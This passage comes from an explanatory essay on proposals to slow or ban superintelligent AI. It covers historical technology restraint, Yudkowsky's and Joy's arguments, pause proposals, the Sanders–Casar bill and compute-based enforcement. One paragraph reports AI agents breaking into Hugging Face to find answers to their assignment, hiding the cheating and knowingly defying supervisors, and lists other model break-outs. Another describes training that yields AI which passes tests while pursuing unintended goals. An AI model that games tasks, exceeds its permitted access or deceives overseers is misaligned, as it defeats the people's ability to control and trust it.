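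*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) questions the second premise. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that nobody makes machines that only hurt their owners. If a superintelligence would probably kill whoever switched it on, anyone who understood this would have no reason to build it. Someone might still build it by mistake or because they underestimated the danger. The premise should therefore say that someone will *believe* they gain.

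Grace uses a simple game to show how much depends on that belief. Two players each decide whether to build an AI, and a player who builds loses one point. A player who builds alone also takes ten points from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, and then both lose ten. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, a player who builds alone loses one point on average, so neither wants to go first. But if the other player is building, joining in loses six points on average and holding back loses ten. Each player should therefore do what the other does.

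With her numbers, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real governments would put the losses from extinction far higher than ten times the cost of building. Even so, two rivals can face the same machine and behave quite differently, depending on how dangerous they think it is.

This also shows a gap in the third premise. Nobody can stop everyone from eating sand, as Grace says, but hardly anyone wants to eat it, so hardly anyone does. Even without a world government, a technology can remain unbuilt if enough people decline to build it for their own reasons.

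### Have people ever held back a technology?

Human reproductive cloning is an encouraging example of restraint. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. One group claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence, and nobody has made a credible claim since. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle. As with AI, the skills are spread across many countries, and no single authority could have stopped everyone. But few people want a clone, and a country gives up no military or economic advantage by banning them. A failed cloning experiment would also produce a sick or dead child, whereas an AI company can run many failed experiments without outsiders noticing.

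Biological weapons resemble AI more closely because states develop them in secret and the same laboratories can make vaccines. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a Soviet promise to do the same, and a 1972 treaty banned the weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The third premise was right in this case, since the treaty didn't stop everyone. The American decision was also easier than giving up AI would be, because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the side that uses them, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and no company was making large profits from biological weapons.

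The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests shows that bitter rivals can agree to limit a technology both consider vital. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain accepted it in 1963. France and China held out, testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but no country has done so since. However, the ban was far easier to check than a limit on AI training would be, and the superpowers kept developing nuclear weapons by testing underground. A comparable AI agreement might forbid some especially risky kind of training while progress continued by other means.

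The three cases show that people sometimes hold back a technology, but not that countries would give up one as profitable and militarily useful as AI, especially when cheating is hard to detect.

Grace has a longer list, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetic modification. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also mentions penicillin, which nobody seriously tried to turn into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed that the mould killed bacteria. Such delays suggest that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. But a list of technologies that people slowed down can't show how often such efforts succeed, because it leaves out the failed attempts. The pressure behind AI is also unusually strong, with companies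 investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

More importantly, Grace thinks people often mistakenly treat every force as either zero or infinite. They reason that delaying AI is pointless if nobody can delay it forever, or that a rule is worthless if it doesn't cover every dangerous project. But a ten-year delay would matter a great deal to people who might otherwise die in the first year, and to researchers trying to make AI safe.

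Grace was writing mainly for AI safety researchers, many of whom feared superintelligence but dismissed slowing it down. She thought they applied a double standard, since they had spent over a decade trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence and then called it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. One of them, Steven Byrnes, had argued that regulation would fail because everyone likes scientific research and the jobs and cures it brings. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should consider it carefully before rejecting it.

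She also asked who "we" are when someone says we can't slow down because China won't. If the United States would accept limits but fears China would refuse, China is in an excellent position to propose them. This is true, but it doesn't help an American who has no influence over the Chinese government.

### Does it matter what one person does?

Believing that the singularity will happen is different from believing that nothing one does makes any difference. Seat belts save lives even though everyone eventually dies. Similarly, superhuman AI could be certain to arrive while its date, safety and ownership were still undecided. Conversely, governments could be able to prevent it even if a truck driver in Minnesota had almost no say.

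Confusing these claims is a mistake that ancient philosophers called the lazy argument. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so you needn't call one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover because you call a doctor. Similarly, even if humanity is certain to survive the singularity, it may survive because people worked to make AI safe.

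The claim that one person makes almost no difference is harder to answer. Suppose a year of volunteering lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 100 billion. A volunteer who cares only about their own survival gains almost nothing. But with about eight billion people alive, the effort saves 0.08 lives on average. The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the year's work does about as much good as giving them $400. Most volunteers could help more people by taking a paid job and donating some of the money.

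If the effect were a hundred times larger, the year would be worth a donation of $40,000, and volunteering would look like an excellent use of time. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Inaction is therefore reasonable for people who have little influence and something better to do, as long as they don't assume that nobody else has influence either. This excuse is much weaker for engineers, investors and legislators, and it hardly applies to things that take five minutes, such as writing to a representative.

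### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a blog post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was adopting a strategy of "death with dignity". His pessimism was sincere, though the date and title were partly a joke. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make superintelligence safe, and that even doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%".

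Yudkowsky thought that the odds of survival were terrible but that actions could change them, so his view differs from fatalism, which holds that no action can change the outcome. He defined dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds the same amount. Going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds one unit, and so does going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. The second improvement would save about 1.3 billion lives on average, compared with eight million for the first. The logarithm makes the first feel worthwhile too, which matters to people whose best efforts would otherwise seem to achieve nothing.

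In the post, Yudkowsky considers whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. He answers, "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve the odds. He also warns that despair encourages people to make plans that work only if some convenient assumption is true, and to do unethical things because the situation seems desperate.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* reads the original post as a remedy for passivity. People who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, even when some actions would help a little. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. Pursuing dignity instead of victory gives them a goal they can reach.

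The remedy can also discourage people. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but found the "die with dignity" slogan "demotivating and depressing". He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where an out is a card that could still win a losing hand and a good player plays as though it will come. Among readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post, one said it had finally convinced him to work on AI safety and another expected it to discourage many people, but nobody tested which reaction was more common.

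MIRI didn't give up. Two years later, *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the organization had become even more pessimistic about making AI safe in time, and that its new top priority was public communication and policy change.

### How inaction can fulfil its own prediction

Suppose each of 100 engineers would refuse to work on a dangerous AI if they expected at least 40 of the others to refuse. If they all expect only ten refusals, nobody refuses, the company builds the AI, and their pessimism seems justified. If they all expect 60 refusals, all 100 refuse. Only their expectations differ between the two cases. Open letters can matter even when they bind nobody, partly because they show each signatory how many others agree.

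The people building AI can fulfil the prediction more directly, because a company that believes superintelligence is coming anyway has a strong reason to get there first. *Making AI Inevitable* concludes that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Politicians can do the same by ruling out options. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had called for a pause, but he treated one as unfeasible because the genie was already out of the bottle. He wasn't passive about AI in general, since he also proposed requiring companies to get licences for advanced systems. But unlike a truck driver, a senator who says that nobody will slow AI down makes a slowdown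 a little less likely.

Several scholars blame AI executives for spreading the belief. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published in 2024, and argues that they present the choices of particular companies and investors as a historical process that no one chose. Altman, for example, describes thousands of years of discovery leading to computer chips and then to AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives write, found that the most common themes were a nearly utopian future and technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. These studies show how the executives write, but not whether readers believe them. Executives can also change their position, as Amodei did when he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

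Critics of the industry can also persuade themselves to do nothing. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), some critical scholars see reform as futile, and this view narrows the options much as the executives' essays do.

Believing in success doesn't guarantee it. If a rival laboratory abroad would build the AI anyway, the 100 engineers can't prevent it by trusting one another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) accepts that thinking about technology's own logic helps identify real constraints, such as limits on energy, but argues that this approach neglects what individuals and organised groups can do.

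### How many people feel powerless?

There is little direct evidence about AI. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos polled more than 4,400 American adults, and Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67 per cent expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. But "our" presumably means humanity's, so someone could agree and still join a protest, or even join one for that reason.

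An Ipsos poll from March 2026 comes closer to measuring resignation. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 per cent must have agreed with both. Some of them may have given up hope of a slowdown. Others may think it wise to learn about AI whether or not development slows.

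These figures don't show how many people think superhuman AI is inevitable, how many feel unable to influence it, or whether either belief stops them from acting. Theusch and Opp illustrate two attitudes, but their examples don't show how common those attitudes are.

Research on other subjects suggests that feeling powerless does make people less likely to act. In 2008 the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and two colleagues pooled 182 results from studies of collective action, such as protests. People who believed their group could succeed were moderately more likely to take part or to say they would. The evidence is mostly correlational, and taking part may itself make people more confident.

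In experiments published in 2012, Kristin Laurin and colleagues tested the effect of inevitability more directly. They told some people that a lower speed limit was definitely coming and others that it was likely but could still fail. Those told it was certain became more favourable to it, while the others became more hostile. If the same happens with AI, calling it inevitable would weaken opposition, and calling it likely could strengthen it. But a speed limit is a far smaller change than the singularity, and the experiments measured opinions rather than willingness to act.

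## What would relinquishment advocates give up, and does their case hold?

Relinquishment advocates think people can decline to build superhuman AI, rejecting the passive watcher's assumption that somebody will build it regardless. They disagree about how much AI to give up and for how long. The mildest proposal would have delayed the largest models by six months. The strictest would limit AI research worldwide for as long as the danger lasts.

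### Bill Joy's three technologies

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and he was disturbed that someone he respected expected them soon. In *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired*, he set out his fears about genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included AI) and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules.

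The products of all these technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a microbe or machine that copied itself every hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after two days if it never ran short of materials. Joy also thought the new technologies would be easy to misuse. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected that knowledge alone would be enough to engineer a plague, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

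Joy had a different fear about AI. Kurzweil had reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which people leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes so complicated that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People could lose control this way without a robot rebellion or an intelligence explosion. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the argument.

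Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment and rejected both. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and our problems might follow us there. Defensive shields could be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against, since a swarm of tiny machines able to hunt down rogue ones might attack living things too. Buterin's air filters, a later defensive idea, don't have this problem. Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report people who broke the rules. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and that companies would resist.

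His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought nanotechnology's key invention, a machine that assembles things molecule by molecule, would probably exist by 2020, but nobody has built one. He also expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000, and the best AI chips have already roughly reached that.

### What did Joy's critics say?

Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the methods. He thought a broad ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it and would drive the work underground, where people would be less likely to be careful. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only a narrow, plainly dangerous part of a field. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines that can replicate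 in the natural environment, while continuing other work in nanotechnology.

Many of today's relinquishment advocates consider superintelligence too dangerous and want to give it up while keeping most other AI. Kurzweil can't easily agree with them, because superintelligence is the part of AI he most looks forward to.

In 2001 John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They thought he had projected the technology forward but ignored how society would adapt to it. Genetically modified food, for example, had seemed unstoppable until many consumers turned against it. Their argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that leave people out, but a weak objection to relinquishment, because refusing a technology is one way for a society to adapt to it.

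In his reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More accused Joy of ignoring earlier work and called relinquishment unrealistic. In 2010, the law professor John McGinnis argued that relinquishment was impractical because AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate and a government could easily hide its research. An oath would also fail to restrain scientists who were under pressure from their governments, tempted by profit, or unable to predict which discoveries would do harm.

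Hiding the most advanced work has since become harder. Joy feared technologies, such as engineered plagues, that anyone could develop without large facilities or rare materials. For now, though, training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, much as building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials such as uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

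### From six months to no fixed end

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories were meant to use that time to agree on safety rules, though six months was very little time to do so. If they wouldn't stop, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

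The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, replaced the deadline with two conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories would give up less than the 2023 signatories, since companies could keep training larger models as long as none was superintelligent, but the prohibition would last much longer. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry all signed. Such different people could agree partly because the statement is only about thirty words long and doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

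Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the institute, had published a more detailed plan that March in *Keep the Future Human*. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can be a useful tool, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well but does nothing else. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three. He would also cap training at 10^27 operations and limit how fast a finished system can run to 10^20 operations a second. Without the speed limit, developers could get around the training cap by giving a finished system more computing power to produce better answers.

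Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a worldwide halt, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty along these lines two months after the book came out. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise runs above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

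### What is in the Sanders and Casar bill?

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines it as any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, which Orlando Advocate reprints as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering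 humanity.

The change matters because today's best models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks. Under the September 3 wording, a court might have ruled that products on sale were illegal. The newer wording sets a higher bar, but it still doesn't settle how to count domains or which humans a system has to beat.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary applies the pause to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, which is above that threshold. The Congress Docket summary of another Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, gives a threshold ten times higher.

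The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had filled its posts and written its regulations. From then on, developers and sellers of advanced AI could operate only if the department had granted them a charter. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) adds that new systems would need federal approval before deployment. These conditions for ending the pause would give a president a lot of control over its length, since one who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty and one who favoured AI could end it quickly by appointing sympathetic officials.

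People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as legal action to dissolve the company permanently. Sanders had already proposed a blunter bill in March, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

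The superintelligence ban was not yet law when Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he looked forward to working with colleagues to pass a pause and a ban. Fortune had considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

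The table lists the five proposals, roughly in order of how much AI development each would stop.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | All weaker AI, however large |
| Open letter (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Use of existing models and training of smaller ones |
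| Aguirre's plan (2025) | Training above 10^27 operations, and very fast running of finished systems | No fixed end | Specialised or less autonomous AI |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | Superintelligence, and for now the development of systems above 10^25 operations | The ban permanently, the pause until a new department has rules | Smaller systems, and later those with a charter |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Training above 10^24 operations, and much AI research | Until development is safe | Existing AI and small, supervised training runs |

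### The argument for a ban

Most of these proposals depend on the same argument:

1. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. If control failed, nobody could undo the result.
3. The world can afford to wait.
4. Governments can verify and enforce a ban in the meantime.
5. Therefore, governments should ban superintelligence for now.

Someone who wants a permanent ban needs stronger versions of the first and third premises. They have to think that nobody will ever learn to control a superintelligence, or that humanity is better off without one even if it is safe.

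### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will try to do in new situations. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, training could produce an AI that behaves well in tests but pursues a goal its makers never intended. Such an AI, like the paperclip maximiser, could be dangerous without hating people.

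They also argue that engineers get only one try, because safety methods can be tested on systems too weak to take over but must then work the first time on a system that could.

Critics reply that engineers, unlike evolution, can look inside a model, notice a bad tendency and retrain it. If AI improves in small steps, they can also apply what they learn from each generation to the next. These are good objections to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but they are less persuasive if an intelligence explosion compresses many of those steps into a few months.

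The events of 2026 support the more modest claim that companies can't yet control their systems reliably. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July to look for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk lists similar break-ins by Anthropic and Meta models that got out after people set up the tests incorrectly. None of these systems was trying to take over the world, and people stopped them. Still, a company that can't confine today's models has little basis for promising to confine a superintelligence.

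Supporters of a ban disagree about the size of the danger. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a catastrophe was the most likely outcome. A temporary ban can be reasonable even at Hinton's figure, so the case for one doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

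### What would waiting cost?

Extinction is permanent, and a superintelligence that took control might never give it back. Kaczynski's scenario would also be hard to reverse, even though nobody would have seized power. A ban, by contrast, can be repealed, and Sanders relied on this difference when he said "I would rather be safe than sorry", as quoted in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

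But as Bostrom stresses, waiting also leads to deaths. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He expects more capable systems to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The permanent ban is narrower than he suggests, since it would leave medical AI legal unless it became superintelligent. His description fits the pause much better, because a pause would hold up nearly every new general-purpose model. Specialised tools could still advance, as AlphaFold needed only a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

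A rough calculation shows how long a wait might be worthwhile. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and waiting would eventually remove the danger. Launching now would then kill 800 million people on average. About 62 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence would have saved them all, waiting leads to fewer deaths as long as it takes less than 13 years. With a risk of 1 per cent, the limit is about 15 months, and with a risk of 50 per cent it is about 65 years.

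The calculation overstates the benefit of speed because it assumes that technology would prevent every death, which no technology could do. It also favors waiting by assuming that safety research succeeds. Like Bostrom's model, it leaves out future generations. For someone who cares mainly about living people, a pause of several years is much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

It is also unclear what people would be waiting for. The signatories of the 2025 statement want scientific consensus, but scientists can't test a superintelligence that nobody may build. Partly for this reason, Bostrom would postpone his pause until AGI exists. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested using the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem, which could take decades. More modestly, researchers could study the models they already have, which they still understand little about.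 They could learn a lot without building stronger ones, though perhaps not enough to produce a consensus.

### Would rivals keep building?

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the common objection that an American ban would be "unilateral disarmament" in a race with China. This objection is stronger against the bill than against MIRI's treaty, which would restrict both countries together. The bill would stop American companies at once, while only directing the government to seek agreements abroad and use tools such as export controls.

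In remarks recorded in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar answers that the United States should pursue international agreements, as it did during the Cold War, and that there is still time. The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports his bill, because the main Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons limited both sides. Joy preferred the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own, but AI would be much harder to give up.

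Relinquishment advocates also reply that if nobody can control a superintelligence, China would lose by building one and so has its own reasons to stop. As in Grace's game, the danger would deter China only if its leaders believed in it. An early task for diplomats would therefore be to get both governments to agree on the evidence.

### What would inspectors look for?

An inspector cannot tell by visiting a data centre whether a computer exceeds human performance in most domains. Even developers may not know until they have built and tested a system. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, but it might be too late to destroy one if it is as dangerous as the sponsors fear.

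This is why most of the detailed proposals count computing operations, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The count is only a proxy for danger. GPT-4 is above the bill's threshold but seems harmless compared with today's models, while a cleverly trained model just below the threshold could be more capable. Developers and regulators may also disagree about what to count, for example when a developer uses one model to write training data for another.

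Inspectors would start with the chips. They could record each one as it left the factory, require anyone who owned a large number to keep them at registered sites, and visit to check that none had gone missing. They would also need to see what the chips were doing. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster fits its limit on training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 16 of them would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 operations.

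A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could do it in a month. Those chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about as much electricity as a thousand homes. Such a site would be hard to spot from space, so inspectors would depend heavily on the chip records and whistleblowers. A run of 10^27 operations, Aguirre's limit, would take the same chips about 80 years. Monitoring can therefore catch attempts to build the very largest systems much more easily than it can enforce a low limit.

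Existing chip rules already fail to stop some smuggling. UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified for nearly 12 hours before House committee leaders the day before Sanders's speech, and that they asked about the rerouting of AI chips to China. Current export controls cover only some chips and some buyers. A system that tracked every advanced chip would have fewer gaps, but only if the countries that make and buy the chips cooperated.

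### What happens when computing gets cheaper?

A threshold that works today may not work for long. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, training that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 5.5 × 10^22 in five years, far below the bill's threshold.

Chips get cheaper as well. The table shows what it would cost to match a model that costs $100 million to train today. The top row assumes that the eight-month trend continues and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. The other rows assume that a ban on research slows progress in methods to a quarter of that rate.

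| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on research or chips | $140,000 | $190 |
| Slower research, chips keep getting cheaper | $6.8 million | $460,000 |
| Slower research, chips stop getting cheaper | $27 million | $7.4 million |

The figure of $190 is almost certainly too low. No trend that steep is likely to last a decade, and some of the improvements work well only in very large models. But methods are clearly improving, so a law that limits only the size of training runs will gradually let more dangerous systems through. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has a partial remedy. According to Congress Docket, Congress could approve a new definition of advanced AI proposed by the energy secretary. Lowering the threshold would keep up with better methods, but each reduction would subject more people to inspection.

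MIRI's treaty deals with the cause by restricting the research itself, which makes it more likely to last than the bill but also far more intrusive. Joy pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, don't need to be mined and can be freely copied. Governments would have to stop scientists from publishing certain results, and perhaps from working on them in private. In the United States, such a rule would face serious challenges under the First Amendment.

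### How much power would a ban need?

Kurzweil's fear of a totalitarian state is exaggerated for a ban that lasts a few years. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and most people would never meet an inspector. Governments already forbid private citizens to hold plutonium, and hardly anyone calls that tyranny. The fear becomes more realistic as computing gets cheaper. If a dangerous system could be trained on equipment worth a few hundred thousand dollars, inspectors would have to watch universities and small businesses, and if it could be trained on a desktop computer, they would have to watch everyone.

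Enforcing a ban against other countries could require force. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should treat preventing human extinction by AI as more important than avoiding a nuclear war. He has since stressed that he means action by states under an international agreement, not private violence. A clear threat might make an attack unnecessary, as threats sometimes do in arms control.

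But a threat against a nuclear power is credible only if the government making it would accept some risk of nuclear war. Someone who is almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can defend that risk, but it is much harder to defend for someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, especially if a rival's project might fail or its data centre might not be what it seemed. The same estimate strongly supports inspections, export controls and an agreement between the countries that lead in AI, which are far less dangerous themselves.

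## Who organises against superhuman AI, and by what means?

The groups that organise against superhuman AI are small, and most are only a few years old. They agree that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, but disagree about how long a halt should last and whether campaigners may break the law to get one.

| Group | Founded | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
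| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Open letters, research, large public events |
| ControlAI | 2023 | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Private briefings for politicians, draft laws |
| PauseAI | 2023 | A treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI | Lawful protest, local volunteer groups |
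| Stop AI | 2024 | A permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence | Blockades and other non-violent lawbreaking |

### Persuading politicians one at a time

ControlAI's staff write to politicians who may never have heard of superintelligence, brief them in person or online, and ask them to sign a public statement. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach* that about three full-time advisers started in Britain in December 2024 with no contacts and had 125 signatures by May 2026. Almost half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters signed. Members of the public also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI, and these emails led to perhaps five to ten signatures.

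The study compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. It comes from a group that works with ControlAI and discloses this, and the comparison makes the campaign look slightly better than it should. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI had signed up 125 legislators after sixteen months, but 32 were members of the devolved legislatures and about half the rest were peers, leaving only about 46 MPs. However, the referendum was already a popular cause with well-connected backers, while superintelligence was new to almost everyone in Parliament.

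The statement's 125 signatories warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but they ask only for "binding regulation" of the most powerful systems, not a ban. ControlAI's own position is stricter. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. He overstates this, since researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer, but he is right that a slowdown with no conditions attached still ends in superintelligence.

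Fewer politicians have backed a ban. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help. ControlAI also advised on an amendment, co-sponsored by eleven MPs, that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

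lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Access to ministers matters because backbenchers can raise a subject and embarrass a government, but they seldom write its policy.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute tries to show politicians that people who agree on little else agree about superintelligence. Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn gave it early support, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Signatories of its 2025 statement include the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Trump. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon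 and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cites Moore's signature as evidence of concern on the religious right. The article discloses that Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), nearly 300 people came, including actors, clergy, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other, and both attacked the leaders of AI companies. Sanders hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, whereas Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories.

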